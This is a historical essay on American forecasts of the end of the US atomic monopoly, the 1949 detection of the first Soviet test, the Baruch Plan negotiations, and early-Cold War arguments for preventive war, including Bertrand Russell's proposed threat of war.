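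Part of this accuracy was luck, because the Soviets built their production reactor faster than the Americans had and then lost the time they had gained to breakdowns. Still, the accuracy suggests that American experience was a better guide than some historians allow. Steury says that experience did not offer a valid timetable for the Soviet program, and Houghton accuses Groves of "mirror-imaging", meaning that he assumed the Soviets would do everything the American way. The CIA's analysts would have done better to assume that the Soviets would match the American pace. They treated that pace as the worst case and chose a later date as their best guess, because they expected export controls and the uranium shortage to slow the Soviets down.

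In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent Truman an update, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). The agency reported that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves, so it raised its estimate of the Soviet stockpile in 1955 to at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. But it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first bomb. This is hard to justify, since the supposed lack of uranium was a main reason for expecting a late bomb.

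The analysts were also looking for the wrong type of reactor. A declassified estimate in the National Security Archive at George Washington University lists the stock of heavy water as a limit on Soviet progress and reports not even rumors of suitable graphite. The Moscow Electrode Plant had been making that graphite since August 1945.

The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which American leaders thought they had years to spare, so they broke up the effective atomic intelligence organization they had built against Germany and were in no hurry to replace it. With poor intelligence, analysts kept predicting late dates for the first Soviet bomb, which made improving the intelligence seem less urgent.

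### "Five years"

Gordin argues that forecasters often failed to say what they were forecasting. Having the bomb could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing fissile material, testing a weapon, owning a stockpile or being able to strike the American heartland. These stages were years apart. The Soviet Union had a reactor sixteen months after Hiroshima and tested a bomb after four years. Burr (2009) notes that it did not begin producing bombs in quantity until 1953, so a 1945 forecast of eight years would have been right if it meant an arsenal.

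In September 1945, Groves estimated that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industry if they made a major effort. That meant eight years if one stage had to follow the other, but five if they could overlap, as they had in the United States. On the five-year reading, he was only about a year out. Gordin reads the whole statement as a ten-year estimate because it also included a longer peacetime figure.

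The CIA's September 1948 memorandum gave dates for the first Soviet explosion, but its probable date was off by nearly four years, so vagueness does not explain the error.

Gordin also thinks that "five years" gradually came to mean five years from whenever someone was speaking. He notes that the CIA's two dates in 1948 were five years after the first explosions and five years after the memorandum. The agreement on the number was reassuring, but people had reached it for different and sometimes contradictory reasons.

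Forecasts of when the monopoly would end slipped by only one or two years over about three years. In 1945 and 1946 Szilard, Bethe and Seitz pointed to 1951. In 1948 Compton's minimum and Laurence's estimate pointed to 1952, and the CIA's best guess was 1953. The CIA's range hardly changed from its first estimate, in October 1946, of 1950 to 1953. Groves's forecast moved earlier instead. By 1947 he thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb, several years sooner than he had told the Senate.

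### Were the better forecasts right for the right reasons?

Gordin doubts that the physicists understood the problem better than Groves did. They thought the secret of the bomb was its physics, and that Soviet physicists could work it out. They were right about the Soviet physicists, but the Soviet Union spent most of the four years overcoming the obstacles Groves had named, uranium and industry.

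This criticism fits the Los Alamos scientists well. In September 1945, three hundred of them signed a memorandum saying that another country could probably build a bomb within a few years. They argued that knowing a bomb was possible would let that country skip much of the laboratory work. Their estimate of the date was good, but laboratory work was not on the Soviet critical path for most of the period, so skipping it would mostly not have brought the Soviet bomb sooner.

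Bethe and Seitz considered a country's motives, industry, starting point and access to uranium as well as its scientists. They applied their argument to France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina as well as the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet Union tested a bomb by 1951. Their five-year estimate is best understood as the time a capable country would need if it made the bomb a priority, which the other countries did not do.

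Groves recognized that the timeline depended on effort. In October he testified that a country going all out would need five years, which was only a little over a year too long. A month later he said his estimate of 15 to 20 years assumed that the Soviets would work in complete secrecy. Stalin demanded both secrecy and an all-out effort.

### Building a system to detect the test

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked who was watching for Soviet tests and learned that nobody was. James Forrestal, then secretary of the navy, refused to believe this until he had made some phone calls, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. In June Hillenkoetter estimated that a working system would take two years to set up. General Dwight Eisenhower, the army chief of staff, gave the job to the air force in September. According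 to Northrup and Rock, who wrote about the detection program for the CIA's classified journal, Eisenhower's order provided no money and set no priority.

The Soviet government originally wanted its bomb by about the beginning of 1948. If it had met that date, the United States would have had little chance of detecting the test.

It was not even clear that detection would work. Oppenheimer thought the debris from an explosion high in the air would be too fine and too thinly spread to collect. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company, calculated that the vaporized material would condense into larger particles. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right when collectors thousands of miles away caught radioactive debris, including tiny metal spheres.

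The air force's detection office asked for $30 million in its first year, but the Defense Department cut this to $12 million and then $6 million. A committee under Oppenheimer supported little beyond collecting debris. That was a reasonable choice, since the acoustic and seismic stations gave no warning in August 1949. Analysts found weak signals in the acoustic records only when they went back to look.

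Regular flights between Alaska, Japan and the North Pole began in April 1949, less than five months before the first Soviet nuclear test. The aircraft carried paper filters that trapped particles from the air.

### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter to the air for three hours at 18,000 feet. The filter registered 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. Until 1 August the threshold had been 100, and this reading would not have set off an alert. A second filter from the same flight registered 153, which was above both thresholds.

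The system had already raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes. Staff in Washington plotted the new readings beside a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing, which gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test. Over the next two weeks the air force flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. The British also sent up aircraft after the Americans warned them that the cloud would pass north of Scotland.

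Tracerlab worked out the age of the debris from its isotopes. Fission produces them in known proportions, and each then decays at its own rate. If *R* is the ratio of a fast-decaying isotope to a slow-decaying one at the moment of the explosion, and *r* is the ratio in the sample, then

age = ln(*R* / *r*) ÷ (difference between the two decay rates)

For example, barium-140 loses half its atoms in about 13 days. If a sample contains half as much barium-140 as expected relative to an isotope that has barely decayed, the debris is about 13 days old. Material from a reactor forms over weeks or months, so different pairs of isotopes would give different ages. In this sample the ages agreed, as they would after an explosion, and Tracerlab's date for the explosion was only an hour off.

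The navy got its own evidence from rainwater, which it collected from an aluminum roof at Kodiak, Alaska. It used a standard water-treatment chemical to concentrate the radioactive particles, and the samples were radioactive enough for chemists to separate plutonium from them. Friedman and colleagues, who worked on this project, say they had asked for $80,000 to build a network of such stations, while the air force wanted $32 million for its flights.

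Meanwhile, the Defense Department nearly stopped the detection program. A panel reviewing its budget had recommended spending $1.7 million less for the year than the program had already committed. By 16 September the panel's superiors had agreed, and the department's research board ordered the program to stop spending. Program officials then told the board's chairman what they were working on, and he reversed the order.

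### The announcement

On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) described the unusual radioactivity and offered several possible causes, including an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano and gas from Hanford. A panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, then concluded that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb. But government offices did not share information well. On 20 September, Burr reports, CIA analysts produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman learned the panel's conclusion the same day.

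On 23 September officials met to settle the wording and timing of an announcement about the test. Some wanted to wait a few days for more chemical analysis. Then Stephen Early took a telephone call and told the others that the press had picked up a rumor of the test and would publish it within the hour. The president had to announce the test at once.

In his statement, Truman said that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He added that other nations were bound to develop atomic energy eventually and that his government had always taken this into account (Truman Library, 1949). He did not say how the United States had found out. Soviet leaders had not known that the Americans could detect a test, and they had wanted to keep theirs secret to avoid encouraging the United States to build more bombs.

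On 17 October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that his agency had not been taken by surprise and that its estimate was only a few months out. The second claim was roughly true of the earliest date he had given Truman, which was ten months late. Senator McMahon then read out the most probable date, mid-1953. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets had found, without help, the best way to make a bomb. Hillenkoetter credited the high quality of Soviet science.

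## How did the Baruch Plan depend on the expected length of the lead?

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a uranium survey near the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at a later stage, perhaps years afterwards. The longer an American official expected the monopoly to last, the more the plan seemed to give away, and the less it seemed to matter if the talks failed. The Soviet government planned to have its own bomb by about the beginning of 1948, so it could expect to reach equality sooner by refusing the plan than by accepting it.

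### Arguments for an early bargain

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist on the Anglo-American project, met Churchill and then Roosevelt in 1944 and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, which warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". This argument applies to a lead of any length, as long as it eventually ends, but Bohr expected the lead to be short. In March 1945 he wrote that simpler ways of making fissile material would probably appear in the very near future, and might put the bomb within reach of any large industrial country.

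Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down in September 1944. Their agreement, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), kept the project secret and called for enquiries into his activities. Gosling notes that Bohr knew the Soviets had been aware of the project since 1942, so secrecy protected less than the two leaders may have supposed.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant, a chemist, told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. According to the Department of Energy's summary, they therefore recommended that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Bush and Conant did not think the United States could keep the monopoly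 on raw materials that Groves was relying on.

Stimson reasoned differently from Bush and Conant, with whom historians often group him. In April 1945 he told Truman that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not stay alone in it indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). In July he still hoped to use "our head-start" to obtain a freer political system in the Soviet Union. By September he had decided that such a demand would only cause resentment. He wrote to Truman that whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered much less than whether they were willing partners when they did (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*). He wanted to approach them soon because he thought negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously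 on our hip" would make them more suspicious and speed up their work on a bomb.

Stimson proposed that the United States stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to make any. It would also impound the bombs it had if all three governments promised not to use one without the consent of the others. He wanted Washington to make the offer directly to Moscow because he did not think the Soviets would take a conference of many small nations seriously.

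In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, reported that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb within four to twenty years. He concluded that the monopoly would last twenty years at most, and that this fact "should serve as the guide to our international policy". He favored a bargain even if the monopoly lasted the full twenty years, because an arms race would still follow.

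Time's *International Heads Up* argued differently, saying that the American advantage would probably last no more than two or three years and that American bargaining power was declining every month. This argument does depend on the expected length of the lead, because if the monopoly were going to last twenty years, waiting another year would reduce that bargaining power only slightly.

### Arguments for waiting

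It is harder to find officials who openly said that a long monopoly was a reason to concede less. In January 1946, Groves told Congress that the United States must either have a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" outlawing atomic weapons or, with its dependable allies, have exclusive supremacy in them. He did not mention a date in that passage, although by then he usually predicted twenty years.

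Zaidi and Dafoe argue that expecting a late Soviet bomb made Groves and like-minded officials more committed to an American arsenal, and that Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would be long came directly from Groves. They also cite research concluding that Bernard Baruch, the financier who negotiated for the United States, did not try harder for an agreement because he thought failure would leave the country dominant for decades. This is a reasonable reading, but it is an inference about motives.

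Officials also had a reason for caution that did not depend on how long they expected the monopoly to last. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that they refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls because the American army was demobilizing while Soviet troops remained a threat in Europe.

The forecasts probably had more influence on how officials viewed the failure of negotiations. If the Soviets were twenty years from a bomb, the United States could make one demanding offer and still have plenty of time if it was rejected. If they were three years away, a year of fruitless talks would use up a third of the lead.

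### From Stimson's offer to the United Nations

In November 1945 Bush proposed a three-stage plan. First, the United Nations would set up an agency to spread scientific information. It would then build up an inspection system while countries gradually exchanged details of their raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

Bush's proposal was close to Stimson's, except that Bush chose the United Nations over direct talks with Moscow. According to the Department of Energy, Secretary of State Byrnes liked going through the United Nations because it avoided any immediate need to deal with the Soviets on substance. Byrnes asked Bush and Groves what the United States would do "with our bombs in the meantime", and they took a day to come up with even a tentative answer.

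Byrnes had taken a harder line, but Zaidi and Dafoe say he came round to cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations, as at the London conference in September. In December he took a version of Bush's plan to Moscow, with one important change that let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. To his surprise, the Soviets agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They insisted only that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where the United States could usually count on a majority.

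Congress was worried about overlapping stages. According to a record in the State Department files, Senator Vandenberg demanded a clarification after seeing the resolution that created the commission. Byrnes then promised that an international authority would be set up in separate stages, each designed to preserve a balance of security. In the same record, Admiral Turner points out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its stock of bombs.

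### An international owner

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out a policy on international control. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, with Oppenheimer as their physicist. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in March.

The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, so a country could build one lawfully and later turn its output into bombs. A paper prepared for the Joint Chiefs, now in the State Department files, also warned that any nation using atomic energy for industry would be a short step from a bomb, and that nobody had yet found a realistic system of inspection.

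The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Countries could still do research and run power stations on "denatured" fuel. The consultants believed nobody could use this fuel in a weapon, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that they were wrong. Ownership would still make cheating easier to recognize, because any national plutonium plant would break the rules. If countries were allowed to run such plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with the plutonium.

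The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If the system collapsed, each major power could seize the facilities on its own soil, and none would have a decisive head start. A seizure would give the other powers a clear warning and some time to respond.

The consultants assumed that the monopoly could not last. In a chapter on the transition, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that opinions about its length differed, but that the situation would have changed profoundly within the next five to twenty years. They admitted that their plan might end the monopoly somewhat sooner. They thought that sharing theoretical knowledge might save a rival no time at all, or "a year or so". Soviet spying probably saved about a year without any agreement.

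The consultants also tried to reassure Americans who feared Soviet cheating. They argued that moving factories would take longer than sharing information, so the American plants would stay in the United States for much of the transition. If the plan broke down, the country would still be ahead.

### Who gives up what, and when

The consultants fixed only the beginning of the sequence. Countries would negotiate the rest.

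| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks in the UN commission | Discloses some secret theory, mostly about peaceful uses; can go on making bombs | Gives up nothing |
| The Authority takes control of raw materials | Shares its knowledge of ores and puts its own supplies under control | Admits surveyors, reveals its uranium and puts its mines under control |
| Later stages, in an order to be negotiated | Closes or transfers its bombs, its fissile material, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos; discloses what it knows about weapons | Closes or transfers any plants of its own; may receive some of the Authority's |
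| Full operation | Owns no bombs or bomb plants | Owns no bombs or bomb plants |

Under the plan's terms, the United States would make the first concession by disclosing secret information before the Authority existed. The consultants warned that a country acting in bad faith could use this information to speed up a bomb program. But the disclosure was worth little to the Soviet Union, which already had the Smyth Report and a detailed description of the implosion bomb.

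The next step, control of raw materials, was far more valuable to the Americans because their forecasts depended heavily on how much uranium the Soviets had, which they did not know. The consultants insisted that the Authority take this step first, as a condition for all further progress. This made technical sense, because an Authority that did not know where the ore was could not rule out a secret program. It also meant that the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium supply while the United States still held all its bombs.

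### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch, who was 75, on the day Acheson's committee delivered the report. Baruch disliked the idea of presenting other people's work and spent several months negotiating changes. He presented the result to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's main addition was a demand for "immediate and certain" penalties for violations, which no country should be able to veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the possible penalties included atomic attack. The consultants had left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies and limited the Authority's ownership to the most dangerous activities.

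Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey of Soviet resources as a "hidden U.S. veto". Washington could study the results and then find a reason to stop before it had given up much. They discuss the survey as part of Baruch's plan, and Baruch did insist on it, but the more generous Acheson–Lilienthal version also began with raw materials and so already had the same problem.

The veto became the most public disagreement, though it would have mattered little in a real crisis. If the Soviet Union seized the Authority's plants and began making bombs, the only effective penalty would be war, which the other powers could wage whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe call the veto "probably strategically worthless" for this reason. It could still matter in ordinary times, because without it the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in any dispute about whether it had broken the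 rules.

### Wallace and the two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice president, objected to the policy in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, he argued, the Soviet Union had to show both cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

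According to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper summary in Papers Past, the United States had a stockpile of bombs, a bomber force and a worldwide network of bases, and Soviet efforts were "small change" by comparison. Wallace called the dispute over the veto irrelevant. He wanted a treaty that set out a definite sequence of steps in advance, so that Moscow would know what it would get and when.

Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, thought several nations would need five or ten years to arm themselves with atomic bombs. He argued that a larger stockpile would then be worth little, because a country that could lose all its main cities would gain nothing from having ten times as many bombs as it needed to destroy its enemy's cities. He therefore thought the United States should use its bargaining power while it still had some, even though the Soviets might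 prefer to stall until they had caught up.

The press obtained the letter in September, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation two days after newspapers reported it. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the deadlock.

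Wallace was right about the order of the disclosures, but a definite schedule would not have solved the problem. Congress would have been very unlikely to agree to give up the bombs on a fixed date regardless of what the inspectors had found by then. But if American concessions depended on the inspectors' findings, the Soviets would still have had to rely on American good faith, as Wallace had complained.

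### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months. They would discuss how to verify compliance only after that. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

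Under the Soviet proposal, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would destroy them, and the Soviet Union would promise not to make any. At first, nobody would be able to check whether it kept that promise. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government did not expect Washington to accept and made the proposal mainly as propaganda.

Giving up the stockpile, as Gromyko demanded, would have been a smaller concession than most Americans supposed. By the official count, the United States had nine bombs in 1946, seven of them built that year. If the convention had failed, the country could have rebuilt its stockpile in little more than a year, provided it still had its plants. But hardly anyone in Washington knew the number of bombs, so the concession looked much larger.

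The Soviet position later became somewhat more flexible. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway traces this change through documents from Stalin's files. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet case was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the idea two days later. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

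Holloway does not read this as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement. He thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly and needed a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan to do so. American officials conceded no more than the Soviets did. They disagreed among themselves about the veto but did not consider concessions on the rest of the plan.

On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. But the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and by then the plan had no real prospects. The vote also showed why the Soviets were unwilling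 to entrust their uranium to an authority that decided by majority.

### Why the Soviet Union had reason to stall

The Baruch Plan would have made the two countries equal at the end of the transition. A Soviet bomb would also bring them closer to equality, so the choice depended partly on which would come first. In the simplest terms:

agreeing brings equality sooner only if the length of the transition is less than the time to a Soviet bomb

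The consultants expected the transition under their plan to take "a period of years". In June 1946 the Soviet government hoped to have a bomb in about a year and a half. It took a little over three years, but the transition might have taken even longer.

The American and Soviet governments could each see the same transition schedule as a large concession on their own part, because they expected the first Soviet bomb at different times. Suppose the transition had lasted ten years, with American bombs staying in the United States until 1956. An American who expected the monopoly to last until 1965, as Groves's forecasts implied, would have thought his country was giving up nine years of it. A Soviet official who expected a bomb in 1948 would have thought his country was being asked to go without one for eight years longer than necessary.

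A shorter transition would have suited the Soviets better, but an American who believed Groves would have thought it gave up even more of the monopoly. Each side judged the offer by its own forecast of how long the monopoly would last, and the American forecasts were much too long. If both governments had expected the first Soviet bomb in 1949, they might at least have argued from the same forecast. On that forecast, a three-year transition would have required the United States to give up almost none of its monopoly.

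This calculation leaves out the fact that one test would not have given the Soviet Union an arsenal equal to the American one, whereas the plan promised that neither country would have any bombs. A government that highly valued disarmament might have accepted a longer wait. But Stalin does not seem to have wanted that kind of equality. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control.

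Negotiating had few disadvantages for the Soviets. Neither they nor the Americans had to stop work during the talks, and Kurchatov started his experimental reactor on 25 December 1946, six days before the commission voted. The Soviet government could also use the talks to criticize American policy in public and to learn what it could about the American program.

### Inspection and bombing targets

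Washington needed inspectors who could find a hidden reactor. To be sure there was none, they would have to go anywhere one might be, including factories, mines and closed towns across the country. Bohr had accepted this in 1945, when he wrote that international control would have to cover all large industrial plants, not only military ones.

The same visits would have helped the American air force, whose crews had poor information about where Soviet industry was. Surveyors looking for uranium would have mapped remote regions and seen the railways and power lines that served them. Even if the inspectors reported only to the United Nations, the Soviets had good reason to assume that some of their findings would reach Washington.

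The United States had less to lose than the Soviet Union from revealing its atomic sites. The Soviets already knew about Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report named all three. They also had no atomic bombs to drop on these sites and no way to reach the American heartland in force. The Soviet government, by contrast, had just removed Sarov from maps and was about to build its plutonium complex in a closed city.

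Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have given them target information and made the Soviet Union easier to attack, when only the United States could carry out an atomic attack. This concern does not depend on bad faith, and it may have been one reason for the Soviet position. That is an inference from the military situation, since Holloway's account of the cables does not give target information as a reason.

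The survey would also have shown how far along the Soviets were. In 1946 they were very short of uranium but were quickly opening mines in eastern Europe, which American forecasters had largely ignored. If Washington had learned that its lead was shorter than it thought, it might have become more willing to compromise. But it might instead have decided that it had to act before the lead was gone, and some Americans did want to force the Soviets to choose between accepting the plan and being attacked. From Moscow's point of view, it was safer to keep its progress secret.

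### Did any offer have a chance?

Stalin's conduct is the best evidence for Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the plan would probably have failed for one reason or another. He ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

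Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which makes his testimony less conclusive. He may have meant that Stalin would have refused any terms, or that Stalin refused because he did not believe the American offer. Holloway's documents come mostly from the last three months of 1946, when neither government was seriously trying to reach an agreement, so they do not show how Stalin would have answered a different proposal a year or two earlier.

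*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996), an essay about Acheson's efforts, gives a more hopeful view of what an agreement could have achieved. According to its summary, "Had Acheson succeeded, the Cold War might not have been." This does not show that he was likely to succeed, and the summary attributes his proposal's defeat to the growing tension between the superpowers.

Approaching Stalin about the bomb in 1944, as Bohr wanted, would have had some advantages. Kurchatov's laboratory then had 74 people, and Stalin did not yet regard the bomb as urgent. Telling him would have revealed little that his spies had not already reported, and might have reduced his suspicion that his allies were preparing to use the bomb against him. But Bohr offered few details about how control would work, and the wartime alliance was already under strain. According to a recollection published in The New York Review of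 Books, Bohr himself was sure the alliance would not survive the peace "as things then stood". He thought openness might change this, though nobody can now test whether it would have.

Stimson's offer of September 1945 is a better candidate, because it was specific and directed to the Soviet Union. Impounding the existing bombs would have been a small sacrifice for the United States at the time, since by the official count the 1945 stockpile held only two, although stopping production would have been a larger one. The Soviets would have faced no survey and no foreign majority, and would have had an equal say over any use of the bomb.

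Those advantages came from leaving out verification. Stimson hoped that trusting the Soviets would make them trustworthy, and his memorandum contains no system of inspection. Stalin had signed the order for his own bomb 22 days before the memorandum. He could have accepted Stimson's terms, kept Kurchatov at work in secret and lost nothing, while the Americans stopped production. He might well have signed such an agreement, but he was much less likely to keep it, and the United States had no reliable way to find out whether he was complying.

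## Why did the United States not fight a preventive war?

No American government adopted a policy of preventive war. For most of the monopoly, an attack on the Soviet Union would probably have started a long war in Europe without reliably stopping the Soviet bomb, and most officials thought they had years left to decide. A few officers, writers and scientists wanted to attack anyway, or threaten to. They were most outspoken in 1950, the year after the monopoly ended.

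### The argument

The case for preventive war has three premises:

1. The monopoly will end.
2. Once both countries have the bomb, they will probably go to war.
3. That war will be much worse than one fought while only the United States has the bomb.

The monopoly was bound to end at some point, and it was easy to believe that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would be worse. The weak point is the likelihood of the later war. Fighting early makes sense only if

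cost of war now < chance of a later war × cost of the later war

If a later war would do three times as much harm as an early one, fighting early reduces the expected harm only if the chance of the later war is more than one in three. Someone who thinks the later war is inevitable only has to believe that it will be somewhat worse. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war, later put the odds of war at six to four. At those odds, fighting early reduces the expected harm if the later war would do over about two thirds more harm than the early one.

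A belief that war is inevitable is also hard to correct. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz points out that a country will fight back if attacked, and the attacker can then take this as proof that the country was hostile all along.

### Officers and writers

Many of the military advocates of preventive war came to the idea through the theory of strategic bombing. They reasoned that nobody could stop every bomber, so the surest defense was to destroy the enemy's air force and the factories behind it before the enemy used them. Dale Smith, an air force writer, wrote that the best defense was "the first offense in force". In 1947 he argued for one-way missions over the Soviet Union, which would have solved the problem of range because the aircraft would not have to return.

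Orvil Anderson, an air force general who ran the Air War College from 1947, made the boldest case for preventive war. In a report on the bombing of Japan, he argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to eventually destroy America, and that destroying that force would therefore be defense rather than aggression. By the same definition, the Soviet Union could have treated the American bomber fleet as an act of war.

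Preventive war had advocates in the navy too. Gentile found a classified memorandum of April 1948 in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly recommended a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. Ofstie had also advised Karl Compton's board, which evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 the board told the Joint Chiefs that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense, and that the United States must be ready to use them before an enemy could do it significant damage.

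The chiefs bracketed these passages when they sent the report to the White House, because they considered such a change a political decision for the president. In his covering letter, Forrestal explained that the passages called for laws to redefine aggression and to make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile treats this as a move towards preventive war. It lies somewhere between preventive war and pre-emption, depending on how early the law would let a president count Soviet preparations as an attack.

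Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, goes further and counts the Defense Department itself among the advocates of preventive war, because plans such as Trojan called for surprise attacks "out of the blue". But Trojan was a plan for winning a war that began with a Soviet invasion of western Europe, not a proposal to start one.

Civilians argued for preventive war in print. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), James Burnham, a former Trotskyist turned fierce anti-communist, argued that a third world war had already begun and that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to build a dominant world position before the monopoly ended. If war was already under way, an American attack would not start it, and there was no need to ask how likely it was. In 1949 George Fielding Eliot, a well-known military commentator, called for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union, backed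 by the threat of attack.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on implosion, favored attacking the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. Blitz quotes a remark attributed to him that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

### Russell and the threat of war

Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War but supported the Second. By 1945 he believed that only a world government with its own armed force could prevent an atomic war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. In a private letter that September, he wrote that an American war against Russia within two years, to set up a world empire, was the only thing that could save the world, but added that he would not dream of advocating it.

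A month later he was proposing in public that the West threaten such a war. Perkins and Blitz have traced how his position changed:

| Date | Occasion | What Russell proposed | Did he expect the Soviets to yield? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | A world confederation; war would be justified if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time to consider | He did not say |
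| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance that tells the Soviet Union to join or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | A threat of war | He had no opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | A threat of war | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | A stronger Western alliance, to show the Soviets they could not win a war | He hoped it would deter them |
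| September 1949 | Article in *The New Leader* | Insisting on international control, "even to the point of war" | He expected them to become more amenable |

Walter W. Marseille, an American who corresponded with Russell, proposed forcing the Soviet Union to accept inspection. Russell replied that this was in effect his own proposal, because the Soviet government would regard forced inspection as an act of war (*BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell 1948).

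Bertrand Russell did not expect a war with the Soviet Union to be short. He thought the Red Army would overrun western Europe and send almost all its educated people to labor camps, where most would die. He expected that the first atomic bombs would have to be dropped on western Europe, since Russia would be out of reach, and that the Soviets could destroy every large town in England even without atomic bombs. He thought America would win in the end. "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while." He did not think the Russians would yield without a war.

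Blitz argues that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat meant to prevent war by getting the Soviet Union to accept international control. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession rather than an execution, unlike a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after a guilty verdict.

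Perkins agrees that Russell never called for an immediate, unconditional attack, but thinks it matters whether Russell expected the threat to work. Replying to Blitz, he objects that Blitz makes the policy sound too mild, as if the worst that could follow a Soviet refusal were another threat. Russell knew that a refusal would have led to war. He told an interviewer in 1959 that you can't make a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

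The disagreement is easier to settle by considering how likely the threat was to work. A threat with a 90 percent chance of working carries a 10 percent risk of war, while one with a 10 percent chance is very nearly a decision to go to war. Blitz is right that a threat leaves the other side a way out, which von Neumann's proposal did not. But Perkins is right about the letter to Marseille. Russell expected the Soviets to refuse and thought the war worth fighting anyway, so making the threat conditional made little practical difference.

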